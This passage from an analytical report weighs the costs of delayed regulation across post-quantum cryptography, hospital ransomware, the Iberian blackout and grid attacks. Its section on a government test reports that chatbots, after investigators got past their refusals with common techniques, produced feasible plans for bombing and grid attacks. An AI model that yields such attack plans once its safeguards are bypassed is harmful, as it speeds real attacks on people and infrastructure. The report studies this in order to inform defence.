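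Planners could not reasonably have set a deadline for this particular discovery, but they could have allowed for the chance of an unexpected one. Suppose that in Mosca's example there is a 90 percent chance that the break is 15 years away, which would expose 2 years' worth of messages, and a 10 percent chance that it is only 2 years away, which would expose 15 years' worth. The expected exposure is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 15 = 3.3 years' worth of messages. The unlikely early break accounts for nearly half of that, and a deadline based only on the most likely date ignores it.

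The early work on standards proved very valuable for a reason its organisers had not planned for. NIST took eight years to get from its call for designs to the first standards. If it had waited for an unmistakable danger and started in December 2026, the same process would have ended in late 2034. This is good evidence for Winter and Bullock's advice to prepare before the danger is clear. The early work also paid off partly through luck, because the weaknesses could have been in the new standards instead. CIRG wants NIST to standardise more methods based on different designs, even less efficient ones, and wants organisations to build systems that can switch methods quickly.

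The known findings would lead to a catastrophe only if an attacker could use them to disable critical infrastructure in many places at once, and officials have reported no such ability. Leaked secrets could do serious and permanent damage to individuals or to a country's defences, but they would not in themselves threaten humanity's survival.

### What earlier action would have cost

Governments could not sensibly have required everyone to switch before the standards appeared in August 2024. An organisation that had relied on SIKE alone in 2020 would have had to start again when it was broken two years later, and its messages would have been exposed. Waiting for cryptographers to test the designs was therefore very useful. Organisations could also act early at less risk by combining a new method with an established one. Google and Cloudflare tried this in 2019 with SIKE and an elliptic-curve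 method, so that an attacker would have had to break both. CIRG still recommends such hybrids.

The delay after August 2024 is harder to defend. In January 2025 President Biden ordered agencies to start requiring post-quantum support in new contracts for product types where it was widely available. President Trump removed that requirement in June 2025. A year later he issued an order calling for a rule that would bind federal contractors by the end of 2030.

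Requirements on new purchases are among the cheapest safeguards, because people replace equipment anyway. Suppose an agency replaces a tenth of its equipment each year, none of the old equipment can support the new encryption methods, and everything must be ready by the end of 2030. If the agency starts buying suitable equipment in January 2027, routine purchases will replace 40 percent in time, and it must scrap the other 60 percent early. Starting in January 2025 would have reduced that to 40 percent. Few certified products were available then, so January 2026 is a more realistic start, and the agency would have had to scrap 50 percent early. The White House has ordered faster certification, which suggests that slow certification was holding buyers back.

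Migrating sooner would also cost more. In July 2024 the White House estimated that migrating the most important civilian systems would cost about $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035. Finishing in five years instead of ten would bring the average payment forward by two and a half years, which at 4 percent interest would add about $0.7 billion. That is a small amount for a government, but this calculation doesn't account for whether it could find enough engineers.

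### The risks of a hurried switch

Soghoian fears that replacing the encryption will be a rushed version of the year-2000 date repairs, without the years of planning and testing that went into them. The November outages showed how changes to old systems can cause failures, whether or not hurried security repairs were to blame. But the NSA warned that delay "exposes sensitive information, increases costs, and disrupts critical mission systems". Both warnings can be right, as they can be about postponed software repairs.

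When Google turned on the new encryption method by default in Chrome in 2024, some servers and network devices could not handle a browser's opening message split across two packets, and connections failed. A public key for the usual version of ML-KEM takes 1,184 bytes, compared with 32 for a common elliptic-curve method, so the message may no longer fit into one packet, which usually holds about 1,500 bytes. People could fix a faulty website in days, but the same fault in equipment that controls machinery would be more serious, and its operators would need time to find it in tests.

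A new method also gives limited protection while a system still accepts the old one. An attacker who can forge an old signature can impersonate a website to any browser that still trusts such signatures, even if the browser and the website both support post-quantum encryption. The last step is therefore to disable the old methods, which cuts off everyone who has not upgraded. According to Johnson, Google has announced that Chrome will stop trusting one common type of elliptic-curve signature from the authorities that vouch for websites.

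The order in which organisations replace their encryption matters more than a single deadline for all systems. They can start with data that must stay secret for decades and equipment that will be hard to replace. Richard Horne, the head of the British agency, wants those with sensitive data or critical systems to speed up but recommends "a measured approach" for most users. For systems that cannot switch yet, the NSA suggests using the old methods with larger keys, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap.

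Secrecy makes it harder to choose that order. An engineer who does not know which method is weak may spend months replacing the wrong one first. Publishing the details would also help attackers, who could act much faster than a hospital or utility can migrate. But withholding the details only delays attackers. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months, though they have not disclosed whether these were the same ones, and they acknowledge that American laboratories are not the only ones doing such research.

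## Hospitals that lose their computer systems

Hospitals are attractive targets for ransomware, in which criminals encrypt an organisation's files and demand money to unlock them. Hospitals have a lot of old software and equipment, and they cannot close while they replace it. Some patients also cannot wait for systems to be restored. A patient who is bleeding, for example, may need matched blood within the hour. The University of Minnesota School of Public Health reports 374 ransomware attacks on American health care providers from 2016 to 2021. The annual number rose from 43 to 91 over that period, and about 44 percent of the attacks disrupted care.

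### Three attacks

| Attack | Way in | What stopped | How long | Known harm to patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry, England, May 2017 | A Windows flaw with a patch available since March | Records, scans and tests at many hospitals | One week | None reported |
| Change Healthcare, United States, February 2024 | A stolen login | Insurance claims, payments and prescriptions | Two weeks for most pharmacies, nine months for the main claims system | Delayed care, with no count of injuries |
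| Synnovis, London, June 2024 | Possibly a login without a second check | Blood tests | Six months, and longer at one trust | Two cases of severe harm and a contribution to one death |

WannaCry spread by itself between Windows computers and was not aimed at hospitals. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), the official British audit, found that it disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run England's public hospitals and related services. WannaCry locked 34 of them out of their devices, and many of the others had shut down their own systems as a precaution. The National Health Service (NHS) cancelled an estimated 19,494 appointments, and five trusts sent some emergency patients elsewhere. A security researcher limited the damage on the first evening by activating a "kill switch" that stopped the program from locking more machines. Trusts reported no harm to patients, but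 NHS England relied on them to report it and did not count the ambulances they turned away.

Change Healthcare passes claims and payments between hospitals, pharmacies and insurers. The American Hospital Association's *Change Healthcare Cyberattack Underscores Urgent Need to Strengthen Cyber Preparedness* estimates that its work touches one in three American patient records. In *Testimony of Andrew Witty* (2024), Witty, who ran Change's parent company, UnitedHealth, told Congress that criminals used a stolen login on February 12 to enter a portal that lacked multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. They spent nine days inside before they locked the systems. Witty said 99 percent of the pharmacies that used the service could process claims again by March 7. KFF Health News' *Change Healthcare's Claims Center Is Back Online Months After Cyberattack*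 (2024) reported that the main claims system came back only in November.

In the hospital association's survey of nearly 1,000 hospitals, 74 percent reported a direct effect on patient care, such as waiting for an insurer to authorise treatment. The association represents hospitals that lost money, and its survey did not measure injuries or deaths. The thieves also took data on about 192.7 million people, according to the American health department's *Change Healthcare Cybersecurity Incident Frequently Asked Questions*, and nobody can undo that theft.

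The evidence of physical harm is clearest for the cyber attack on Synnovis, a laboratory company that tests blood for hospitals and family doctors in south-east London. Two hospital trusts postponed 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures, according to NHS England's *Update on cyber incident* (2024). They postponed 111 cancer treatments in the second week alone (Digital Health, *Thousands of appointments postponed since Synnovis cyber attack*, 2024). Digital Health's *Synnovis cyber attack caused two cases of severe patient harm* (2025) reports that staff later recorded two cases of long-term or permanent damage to patients' health, 11 of moderate harm and more than 120 of low harm.

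King's College Hospital also found that a long wait for a blood test had contributed to a patient's death. Claims Journal's *Cyberattack on UK Health Firm Contributed to Patient Death* (2025) calls this the first known case in which health officials publicly confirmed a link between a cyberattack and a death. The hospital has since said that it cannot determine whether the attack directly affected the outcome.

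NHS England's *Synnovis cyber incident* (2025) reports that services were fully restored in December 2024. But The Record's *Ransomware attack continues to disrupt healthcare in London nearly two years later* found that one mental health trust was still using paper in 2026. By January it had delays in entering 161,560 test reports into patients' records and had logged 122 safety incidents involving wrong, missing or late results.

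### How many patients die

Hospitals rarely attribute a death to a computer failure, so researchers have looked for extra deaths across many attacks. *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) uses records from Medicare, the American public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. In an earlier version of the study, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay identified 74 attacks on 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021.

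Patients who are in hospital on the day of an attack are usually sicker than those who have already gone home, so more of them would die even without an attack. The researchers therefore measured the same difference at similar hospitals in the same state that were too far away to receive the attacked hospital's patients.

1. At the comparison hospitals, patients in bed on the day of the attack were 2.77 percentage points more likely to die in hospital than patients discharged in the previous five weeks.
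2. At the attacked hospitals, the difference was 3.95 points.
3. The attack therefore accounts for about 3.95 − 2.77 = 1.18 points.

After adjusting for patients' age, illnesses and treatment, Neprash and colleagues estimated that the attacks raised the death rate by 1.27 percentage points, an increase of about 34 percent over the average of 3.74 percent. The increase was about 38 percent when they used hospitals that were attacked later as the comparison group.

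The size of the effect is uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to 2.1 points, and without the two largest attacks the result is only marginally significant. The earlier version, which used a broader set of comparison hospitals, estimated the effect at 0.77 points. That version also found no similar increase in deaths within 30 days of discharge, so some of the extra patients who died in hospital might otherwise have died soon after going home. The study does not cover younger patients or people with private Medicare plans.

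The attacks caused about 86 deaths over six years, by a rough calculation that counts only Medicare patients already in hospital when an attack began. The 148 attacked hospitals in the published comparison each admitted about 3,334 Medicare patients a year. If each patient stayed five days, a hospital had about 46 of them in bed on any day. An extra risk of death of 1.27 percentage points then means 148 × 46 × 0.0127 ≈ 86 deaths.

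Some of those people go to other hospitals. Neprash and colleagues found no clear rise in deaths among patients already in bed at neighbouring hospitals, but new emergency patients may fare worse. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a review, describes a study of cardiac arrests at hospitals near an attacked one. The share of patients who survived with good brain function fell from 40 percent to 4.5 percent, though the study was small and the true effect could be much smaller. The review also describes slower harms. For example, after an attack in New Zealand, the number of patients waiting four months for planned surgery rose by 25 percent.

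### Why the harm spreads

Neighbouring hospitals are the main reason a local attack does not kill more people. McGlave and colleagues found that these hospitals absorbed nearly all the emergency visits that attacked hospitals lost. But this also spreads the strain. Attacks hit only about 4 percent of American hospitals between 2016 and 2021, yet they affected one in four hospital markets.

Diverting patients to neighbouring hospitals helps less when those hospitals depend on the same supplier. Synnovis served several hospital trusts as well as family doctors in six London boroughs, so a patient sent to the next hospital could not necessarily get a blood test there. A large laboratory can be cheaper and better equipped than several small ones, but it needs a substitute that can take over its work. Changing suppliers in an emergency is hard. 67 percent of hospitals in the hospital association's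 survey found it difficult or very difficult to switch from Change to another claims service, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *94% of hospitals take financial hit from Change hack*.

Hospitals can fall back on paper, but a doctor cannot read an old allergy record that exists only on a locked server. Working on paper also takes more staff, because people must copy results by hand and carry them between wards, and younger staff may never have worked that way. *Media Framing and Portrayals of Ransomware Impacts on Informatics, Employees, and Patients* describes a trauma centre where trainee doctors who were good with digital systems struggled to adapt, and senior surgeons had to teach them the manual methods during the attack. A hospital could teach these methods beforehand and keep recent copies of essential records offline, but this would take staff time away from patients.

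### Dependence on clinical AI

AI could add to this loss of skill. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one potentially precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of cases before the centres introduced it and 22.4 percent afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in workload or in the mix of patients could explain part of the fall.

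Doctors may also trust a faulty tool. In Dratsch and colleagues' *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), 27 radiologists assessed breast scans with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The most experienced were right about 82 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46 percent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80 percent to 20 percent. An attacker who secretly altered such a tool might do more harm than one who switched it off, because staff would not know to rely on their own judgement.

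These findings do not show that hospitals should avoid AI. Suppose a tool raises detection by six points while it works, and lost skill lowers detection by six points when it fails. If it fails for one week a year, patients still benefit in the other 51. The danger is that many hospitals renting the same model could all lose it in the same week. Regular practice without the tool would preserve some skill. *Understanding the Risks and Benefits of Implementing AI-Enabled Remote Patient Monitoring Systems* notes that digital monitoring also exposes more patient data to attack.

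### Warnings before WannaCry

WannaCry is one of the clearest cases of harm from delay, because the safeguard already existed. Microsoft issued the patch in March 2017, and the NHS's technology agency told trusts to install it on March 17 and again on April 28. The attack came on May 12, eight weeks after the first alert and far longer than the two weeks of testing that made sense in the earlier banking example. Most of the infected NHS devices ran a version of Windows that the patch would have protected, and better firewall settings would have protected unpatched devices too.

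About 5 percent of NHS computers and equipment were harder to fix because they still ran Windows XP, for which Microsoft had stopped issuing regular patches. It was built into some scanners that only the manufacturer could update. The government had warned trusts in 2014 that they needed plans to move off it by April 2015. This is an ordinary kind of entrenchment, since hospitals keep using scanners that work even when their software is old.

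The central failure was that nobody checked whether trusts had installed the patch. The agency had inspected 88 trusts before the attack and failed them all, but it could not force them to act. Two official reviews in July 2016 called for evidence that organisations were improving their security, but the health department didn't publish its formal response until a year later, after WannaCry. Yet on the day of the attack, officials set up a system that required trusts to confirm by midnight that they had installed the patch. If they had done this in March, many trusts would probably have escaped infection. The same eight-week delay would be more dangerous today because AI now helps attackers find flaws.

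### Rules since the attacks

British regulations have required hospital trusts to manage cyber risks since 2018, and NHS England now monitors more than two million computers for threats. But the next major failure, the Synnovis attack of June 2024, started at a supplier, which the regulations covered mainly through its contracts with hospitals. The government announced a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill the following month but didn't introduce it in Parliament until November 2025, 17 months after the attack. The bill would let regulators place duties directly on critical suppliers, including companies that run diagnostic tests for the NHS.

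American rules on health data date from 2003 and do not specifically require multi-factor authentication. In January 2024, a month before the attack on Change, the health department published voluntary security goals that included it. In January 2025 the department proposed making multi-factor authentication compulsory, along with encryption and plans to restore critical systems within 72 hours. Organisations would have had about eight months to comply after the department published a final rule, so the earliest possible deadline was September 2025, more than 18 months after the attack.

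A law might not have prevented the breach at Change. UnitedHealth had bought the company in October 2022, and Witty acknowledged that a failure to update its security procedures afterwards contributed to the breach, according to Nixon Peabody's *Change Healthcare cybersecurity breach impact on healthcare providers* (2025). Somebody would still have had to find the unprotected portal in the 16 months between the purchase and the attack. The health department opened an investigation in March 2024 but had announced no findings by November 2025, so other companies had few official lessons to learn from.

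The main objection to the American proposal is its cost. The health department estimated it at about $9 billion in the first year, and rural hospitals would have to pay their share from tight budgets. The 86 deaths calculated above average about 14 a year, which comes to $140 million a year if each life is valued at $10 million. Even if the true number were several times higher, preventing those deaths alone would not justify the whole package. Any justification also has to count stolen data, lost revenue and the chance of a much larger failure. But a second login check costs little compared with rebuilding a hospital's network, so the government could require that first. Witty supports compulsory minimum standards, provided that poorer hospitals get money and training to meet them.

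### How large the harm could be

If every American hospital lost its computers at once, the outage could affect the roughly 500,000 patients in bed on any day. The hospitals also admit about 650,000 patients a week, or 34 million a year.

1. An extra risk of 1.27 points for everyone in bed would cause about 6,350 deaths.
2. McGlave and colleagues found an extra risk of up to 0.54 points for patients admitted during the first week of an attack. If that risk continued, it would cause about 3,500 deaths a week.
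3. Over four weeks, the total would be 6,350 + 4 × 3,500, or about 20,000 deaths.

This figure is too high in one respect, because Medicare patients are older than average. But it omits people who never reach a hospital, and in a national failure, neighbouring hospitals couldn't take diverted patients. If these two factors made the toll five times higher, about 100,000 people would die in four weeks. At that rate, a million deaths would take an outage of about 40 weeks, or a four-week outage across countries with ten times as many hospital patients.

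The CrowdStrike failure is the closest hospitals have come to a simultaneous outage. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports network disruptions at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals studied. To cause a catastrophe, a fault would also have to destroy backups, take weeks to repair, and affect many countries whose hospitals use different record systems.

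A pandemic would make an outage deadlier because neighbouring hospitals would already be full. At the worst point of Covid-19, in January 2021, countries reported roughly 100,000 deaths a week. If every hospital in the world had lost its computers for four weeks, and those deaths had risen by 34 percent as a result, about 136,000 more people would have died. A much deadlier disease, perhaps one made with AI's help, could bring the extra deaths to a million.

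A pandemic may make a large cyberattack on hospitals more likely. McGlave and colleagues cite documents showing that ransomware groups deliberately targeted health care during Covid-19. An Indiana hospital found attackers in its network just as it was coming out of a weeks-long surge of Covid patients, according to GBH's *Cyberattacks on health care are increasing* (2023). Multiplying the separate probabilities of the two events would therefore underestimate the chance of both happening together.

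Even a failure on that scale would not by itself threaten humanity's survival. Most doctors, nurses and medicines would still be in place, and hospitals treated patients without computers for most of their history. A long power cut would be harder to manage, because staff can switch to paper records but still need electricity to run ventilators and keep blood cold.

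## Power grids and the systems that depend on them

Hospitals, banks and phone companies keep batteries and generators for power cuts, but most of this backup lasts only hours or days. After that they need the grid, which depends on software, communications and rules for how power plants operate. Gaps in those rules contributed to the blackout in Spain and Portugal on April 28, 2025, which was Europe's worst in over 20 years and was not caused by an attack.

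### How a grid stays in balance

A grid stores very little electricity, so power plants must produce almost exactly what customers use at every moment. Operators monitor this balance by measuring the frequency of the alternating current, normally 50 cycles a second in Europe and 60 in North America. If customers use more than the plants produce, the heavy generators that spin in step with the grid slow down and the frequency falls. Automatic controls then raise output at plants held in reserve. If that is not enough, other controls cut power to blocks of customers.

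All this has to happen very quickly. Suppose the spinning machines on a European grid hold enough energy to meet all demand for four seconds, and the grid suddenly loses 10 percent of its supply. Each second, the frequency initially falls by

50 × 0.10 / (2 × 4) ≈ 0.6 cycles per second.

If a European grid suddenly loses 10 percent of its supply, its frequency can fall to 49 hertz, the level at which grids there start cutting off customers, in under two seconds. In a connected network ten times as large, the same loss is only 1 percent of supply, and the frequency falls a tenth as fast. This is a major reason countries connect their grids, although a connection can also carry a disturbance across a border.

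Voltage, which is roughly the electrical pressure on a line, also has to stay within limits. Power plants and special devices control it by supplying or absorbing reactive power, which is energy that flows back and forth without doing useful work. If voltage or frequency strays too far, a generator disconnects automatically to avoid damage. But losing that generator may push the grid further out of balance, causing others to disconnect.

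### Ninety seconds in Spain

Spain's grid operator had scheduled ten thermal plants to control voltage on April 28. The Government of Spain (2025) found that one of them became unavailable the evening before, and that the operator did not replace it for the middle of the day. Shortly after noon, there were unusual swings in power on the grid. The operator reduced them with standard measures, which also raised the voltage. It ordered another plant to connect, but connecting would take an hour and a half.

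*Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), an investigation for ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, traces the collapse second by second.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Plants producing 355 megawatts disconnect in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 megawatts disconnect in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 megawatts disconnect in five provinces |
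| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls, and Spain and Portugal lose step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

The disconnections in the table total 2,010 megawatts, about 8 percent of Spain's demand, which was 25,638 megawatts according to Digital Substation. Many more plants then disconnected. According to Euronews (2025), Spain lost 15,000 megawatts in five seconds, about 60 percent of its supply. The problem was too much voltage. Automatic controls cut off customers, as they are designed to do when there is too little power, but removing customers tends to raise voltage further.

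Several weaknesses had left the grid with too little control over voltage. Many wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output and did not adjust when the voltage rose. Some conventional plants also absorbed less than they should have. Spanish rules required conventional plants to meet their targets at least 75 percent of the time, but set no response time and no financial penalty for missing them. Staff had to switch on voltage-lowering devices by hand, and when the voltage surged they had connected only about 58 percent of the available capacity. Spain also allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its 400-kilovolt lines, compared with 420 in Portugal, so the voltage could not rise much further before generators disconnected.

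ENTSO-E's president, Damián Cortinas, blames voltage control rather than renewable energy for the blackout, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026). Wind and solar plants can regulate voltage if the rules require it. Spain's procedure for voltage control dated from 2000, when the country had few such plants. The regulator approved a new version that included wind and solar plants in June 2025, less than seven weeks after the blackout. Most of the drafting had almost certainly been done before the blackout, so this looks like a case of governance delay. An earlier rule would have made the blackout less likely, though plants would have needed time to adjust their controls, and the operator would still have been one thermal plant short.

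More than 75 people, working in six teams, checked the grid operator, the control centres and the power plants, and found no evidence that a cyberattack caused the blackout. They did find security weaknesses that attackers could use in future. Neither investigation lists AI among the causes, so the duties Europe postponed for AI in electricity supply would have made no difference.

### Restarting a dead grid

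Most power plants need electricity to start, because their pumps, fans and controls run on it. After a total blackout, operators therefore begin with the few plants that can start alone, usually hydroelectric dams or gas turbines with their own batteries or diesel engines. This is called a black start. Operators connect some customers to each plant to form a small grid, wait for its frequency to settle, and then add more plants and customers. If they add too many customers at once, the generators slow down and the small grid collapses. When several small grids are stable, they synchronize and join them.

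Spain could also draw power from its neighbours. One line from France was live again after 11 minutes and the link to Morocco after 31, according to a chronology in *2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*. Portugal is connected only to Spain, and its first black-start plant did not start running until more than three and a half hours after the collapse. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, had restored 99.95 percent of demand by 7 a.m. the next day. According to Digital Substation, full restoration took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

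That is fast for two whole countries, but the conditions were favourable. The lines and plants were undamaged, the weather was mild, and the rest of Europe still had power. The ENTSO-E panel recommends improving black-start plants, how they are tested, and the communications that operators use during a restart. Operators cannot black out a country to test these, so a fault in one may stay hidden until a real blackout.

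### Phones, payments and deaths

Internet traffic fell by 90 percent in Portugal and 80 percent in Spain, and people paid in cash because cards did not work, according to the Ukrainian outlet Babel. Phone masts usually have batteries for a few hours at most, so a network can work at the start of a blackout and fail later. Babel reports that some hospitals closed, but Carbon Brief quotes *El País* as saying that the power cut had not affected them. Most hospitals have generators, and the power came back before many of them could have run out of fuel.

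Officials counted eight deaths from the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout, four of them from fires or fumes after people used candles, heaters or generators at home. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) compared all deaths with the number expected from earlier years. It estimated 167 extra deaths in Spain on the day of the blackout and the two days after it, with a plausible range of 28 to 300. Women over 84 accounted for more than half of them. There was no clear rise in Portugal. There was also no clear rise in Spain over the whole week, so the blackout may have shortened some very frail people's lives by only a few days. An earlier paper, *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025), estimated 147 extra deaths, with a range that included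 zero.

Other blackouts have been deadlier relative to how long they lasted. A study cited by Konstantinoudis and Riou linked the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States to a 25 percent rise in deaths from causes other than accidents. After a typhoon cut power in Tokyo in 2019, deaths rose by about 11 percent over three days.

### Attacks on power systems

Hackers have caused blackouts in Ukraine. On December 23, 2015, they took remote control of computers at three regional electricity companies and switched off about 30 substations, cutting power to some 225,000 customers. They also wiped computers and flooded a call centre with calls so that customers could not report the outage. Staff drove to the substations and restored power by hand within about six hours. About a year later, attackers cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour, using malicious software that could send commands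 to grid equipment by itself. They also tried to disable protective devices, apparently so that equipment would be damaged when staff switched it back on, but failed.

In December 2025, attackers struck about 30 wind and solar sites in Poland and a plant that heats the homes of almost half a million people. They damaged control equipment and cut remote contact with the sites, but electricity and heat kept flowing. The confirmed attacks of late 2026 did less damage. An intrusion in October disrupted billing and phones at a Colorado electricity cooperative (Topping, 2026). *Russian hackers target Kyiv electric utility website amid widespread power outages* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a December attack on a website that Kyiv's residents use to plan around power cuts. *U.S. energy utilities in crosshairs of Iran-linked hackers* (Geller, 2026) reports a warning from the security company Palo Alto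 Networks that a group linked to Iran has begun a more destructive campaign against U.S. energy companies.

Missiles and drones have done far more damage than hackers. In early November 2026, Russia hit Ukrainian energy facilities more than 20 times in a day, forcing emergency blackouts and leaving Kyiv without water (Mukhina 2026, *One of largest Russian attacks yet on Ukraine's energy system*). On November 13, after further strikes, parts of the country still had all-day blackouts (Zoria 2026). Staff can bypass a hacked computer by operating switches by hand, but they have no similar workaround for a burned-out transformer.

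The 2015 attackers spent months inside the companies' networks before they acted. The work this required has probably limited the number of such attacks, and AI could reduce that work.

### A government test of four chatbots

In November 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, published *Artificial Intelligence*, a report on whether chatbots would help someone plan a physical attack. Investigators had tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok that spring. They randomly assigned two to be tested on planning a bombing and two on planning an attack on the electrical grid, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026).

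All four AI systems produced plans in less than 12 hours. Their safeguards reacted every time, for example by refusing a request or suspending an account, but the investigators got around them with common techniques. GAO then concluded from research, surveillance and expert interviews that the plans were feasible. The information was already available, but assembling it without AI would have taken weeks or months.

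GAO tested each chatbot only once, which is too few times to rank them or estimate how often an attempt would succeed. Less experienced users might need longer. All four companies told GAO they had improved their safeguards since the spring. Carrying out an attack also takes more than a plan. GAO expected the grid plans to cause economic harm, whereas it described the bomb plans as designed for mass casualties. In 2022, gunfire at two substations in North Carolina cut off power to about 45,000 customers for several days. To black out a country, attackers would have to do this at many sites at once and prevent the grid from routing power around the damage.

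The test is still a reason to protect substations as well as put safeguards on chatbots, since a safeguard on one company's model does not stop someone who uses an open-weight model or a map. Federal agencies' first assessments of AI's risks to critical infrastructure were rushed, with a deadline of 90 days. GAO found in December 2024 that even the revised instructions for these assessments did not fully cover how to judge the likelihood of a risk.

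### Power and communications need each other

Skinner (2026), in *What a doomsday cyberattack could look like*, lists water, communications and transport among the services that a major attack on the grid could disrupt. The grid itself depends on some of these services. Control rooms use communication lines to monitor substations, and repair crews need phones, passable roads and fuel. Filling stations need electricity to pump that fuel.

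An ordinary software fault helped cause the 2003 American blackout, which cut power to about 50 million people. An alarm program at an Ohio utility had failed unnoticed, so operators did not realise for more than an hour that their lines were failing. During a severe freeze in Texas in February 2021, utilities cut power to some of the equipment that produces and moves natural gas, which left gas-fired power stations with even less fuel. The grid operator later calculated that the Texas grid had come within five minutes of total collapse.

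Backup power breaks this loop for a time. A control centre with several days of fuel and its own radio network can direct a restart even when the public phone system is down, but one that relies on mobile phones may lose contact with the crews it needs for the restart.

### Data centres that disconnect together

AI increases demand for electricity, and much of the new demand comes from a few very large sites. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in 2024 that data centres used 4.4 percent of American electricity in 2023 and would use 6.7 to 12 percent by 2028. When thousands of chips train a model together, they may all compute and then pause at the same moment, so a site's demand can jump or drop within a second.

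Data centres can also leave the grid all at once. On July 10, 2024, a faulty line in northern Virginia caused six brief dips in voltage within about 80 seconds. Around 60 data centres switched to their own backup power, which removed 1,500 megawatts of demand from the grid. Many had equipment that switched to backup after several dips in a minute and stayed disconnected from the grid until staff intervened. The sudden drop in demand raised voltage and frequency, and grid operators had to bring the voltage down.

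The network absorbed the loss of 1,500 megawatts of data-centre demand because it covers most of eastern North America. On a grid the size of Spain's, that would have been about 6 percent of demand. A sudden loss of demand can raise voltage as it did in Spain, and if the voltage rises too far, generators disconnect too. The data centres' disconnection was a common-mode failure, because they used similar settings and reacted to the same voltage dips.

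Grid operators could require data centres to stay connected through short voltage dips and to reconnect gradually if they do drop off. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's grid standards, made recommendations to utilities about large users in September 2025, but it had written its binding standards for companies that generate and carry power. Data centre owners have a reason to resist such requirements, because their current settings protect expensive chips. The terms are easier to agree on before a data centre is connected, so every year without a rule adds sites that may later have to be changed.

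### How long grid rules take

American regulators have usually tightened the rules after a failure or attack, often years after.

| Event | Later requirement | When it applied | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| North-eastern blackout, August 2003 | Binding reliability standards | June 2007 | Almost 4 years |
| Texas freeze, February 2011 | Winter protection for Texas power plants | December 2021 | Almost 11 years |
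| Gunfire at a California substation, April 2013 | Security plans for the most critical substations | October 2015 | 2½ years |
| SolarWinds hack, December 2020 | Monitoring inside important control networks | October 2028 to October 2030 | Almost 8 to 10 years |

The clearest harm from delay was in Texas. After the 2011 freeze, federal investigators recommended that power plants protect their equipment against cold, but Texas left this largely voluntary. Plants failed again in a worse freeze in 2021, and millions of homes lost power for days. The state attributed 246 deaths to the storm. Mandatory protection would not have prevented all of them. Investigators blamed freezing equipment for about 44 percent of the plant failures and fuel problems for about 31 percent, and some people would have died on icy roads even if the power had stayed on.

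The American security standards cover large power plants and long-distance lines but mostly leave out the local networks that deliver power to homes, the kind hackers attacked in Ukraine in 2015. EU governments had until October 2024 to put a broad cybersecurity law for energy and other sectors into national law, and 23 of the 27 missed the deadline.

Some of this time is justified. Utilities cannot simply switch off a substation to install a patch, and a faulty update could cause a blackout. Customers also pay for new equipment through their bills. But control equipment can stay in service for 25 years. If utilities replace 4 percent of it each year, each year of delay in a security standard for new equipment adds another 4 percent that does not meet the standard, and some of that equipment will still be running 25 years later.

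Large transformers take the longest to replace. They can weigh hundreds of tons, and manufacturers build most of them to order. In 2024 an American presidential advisory council reported waits of 80 to 210 weeks, or about one and a half to four years. Utilities keep and share some spares, but enough spares for a national emergency would have to be ordered years in advance. Data centres now compete for the same factories' output.

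### Could a blackout kill a million people?

The most alarming estimate is for an electromagnetic attack, in which a nuclear explosion high above a country damages its electronics. In 2008 William Graham, who chaired a congressional commission on this threat, told a House hearing that an estimate of nine in ten Americans dying within a year was "in the correct range". The figure came from a novel, and Graham acknowledged that nobody had experience of such a loss.

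The longest modern blackout on a comparable scale followed Hurricane Maria, which destroyed Puerto Rico's grid in September 2017. The last customers waited about 11 months for power. Researchers at George Washington University estimated 2,975 extra deaths by the following February, in a population of about 3.3 million.

1. That is about 0.09 percent of the population.
2. The same share of 340 million Americans would be about 300,000 deaths.
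3. To kill a million Americans, a blackout would have to be more than three times as deadly.

The Puerto Rican figure includes deaths from the storm itself, which makes it too high for a blackout alone. But Puerto Rico received food, fuel and generators by ship and aircraft from a mainland that still had power, and a country in a nationwide blackout could not count on nearly as much help. Water treatment and food distribution might also fail in large cities. A million deaths is therefore credible if most of a large country stays without power for months. The death of nine in ten people is not credible on this evidence, because people would bring generators, trucks and repair crews to the places that needed them most, and would restore some power long before a year had passed.

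No hacker has come close to causing an outage that long. Cyberattacks on Ukraine's grid cut power for hours, and Spain and Portugal recovered from a complete grid collapse within a day. Even after years of bombing, Ukraine's grid still supplies some power, which its operator rations by switching off districts in turn. A months-long national blackout would probably require physical damage to many transformers, from weapons, an extreme solar storm or an attack that made equipment destroy itself.

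Delays in grid rules have already led to deaths in ordinary emergencies. How much delay affects catastrophic risk depends mostly on whether it holds up slow preparations, such as spare transformers, tested black-start plants and communications that work without the grid. If a country postpones these until an attack looks likely, it may have to wait up to four years for the transformers.

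## Autonomous weapons and nuclear command

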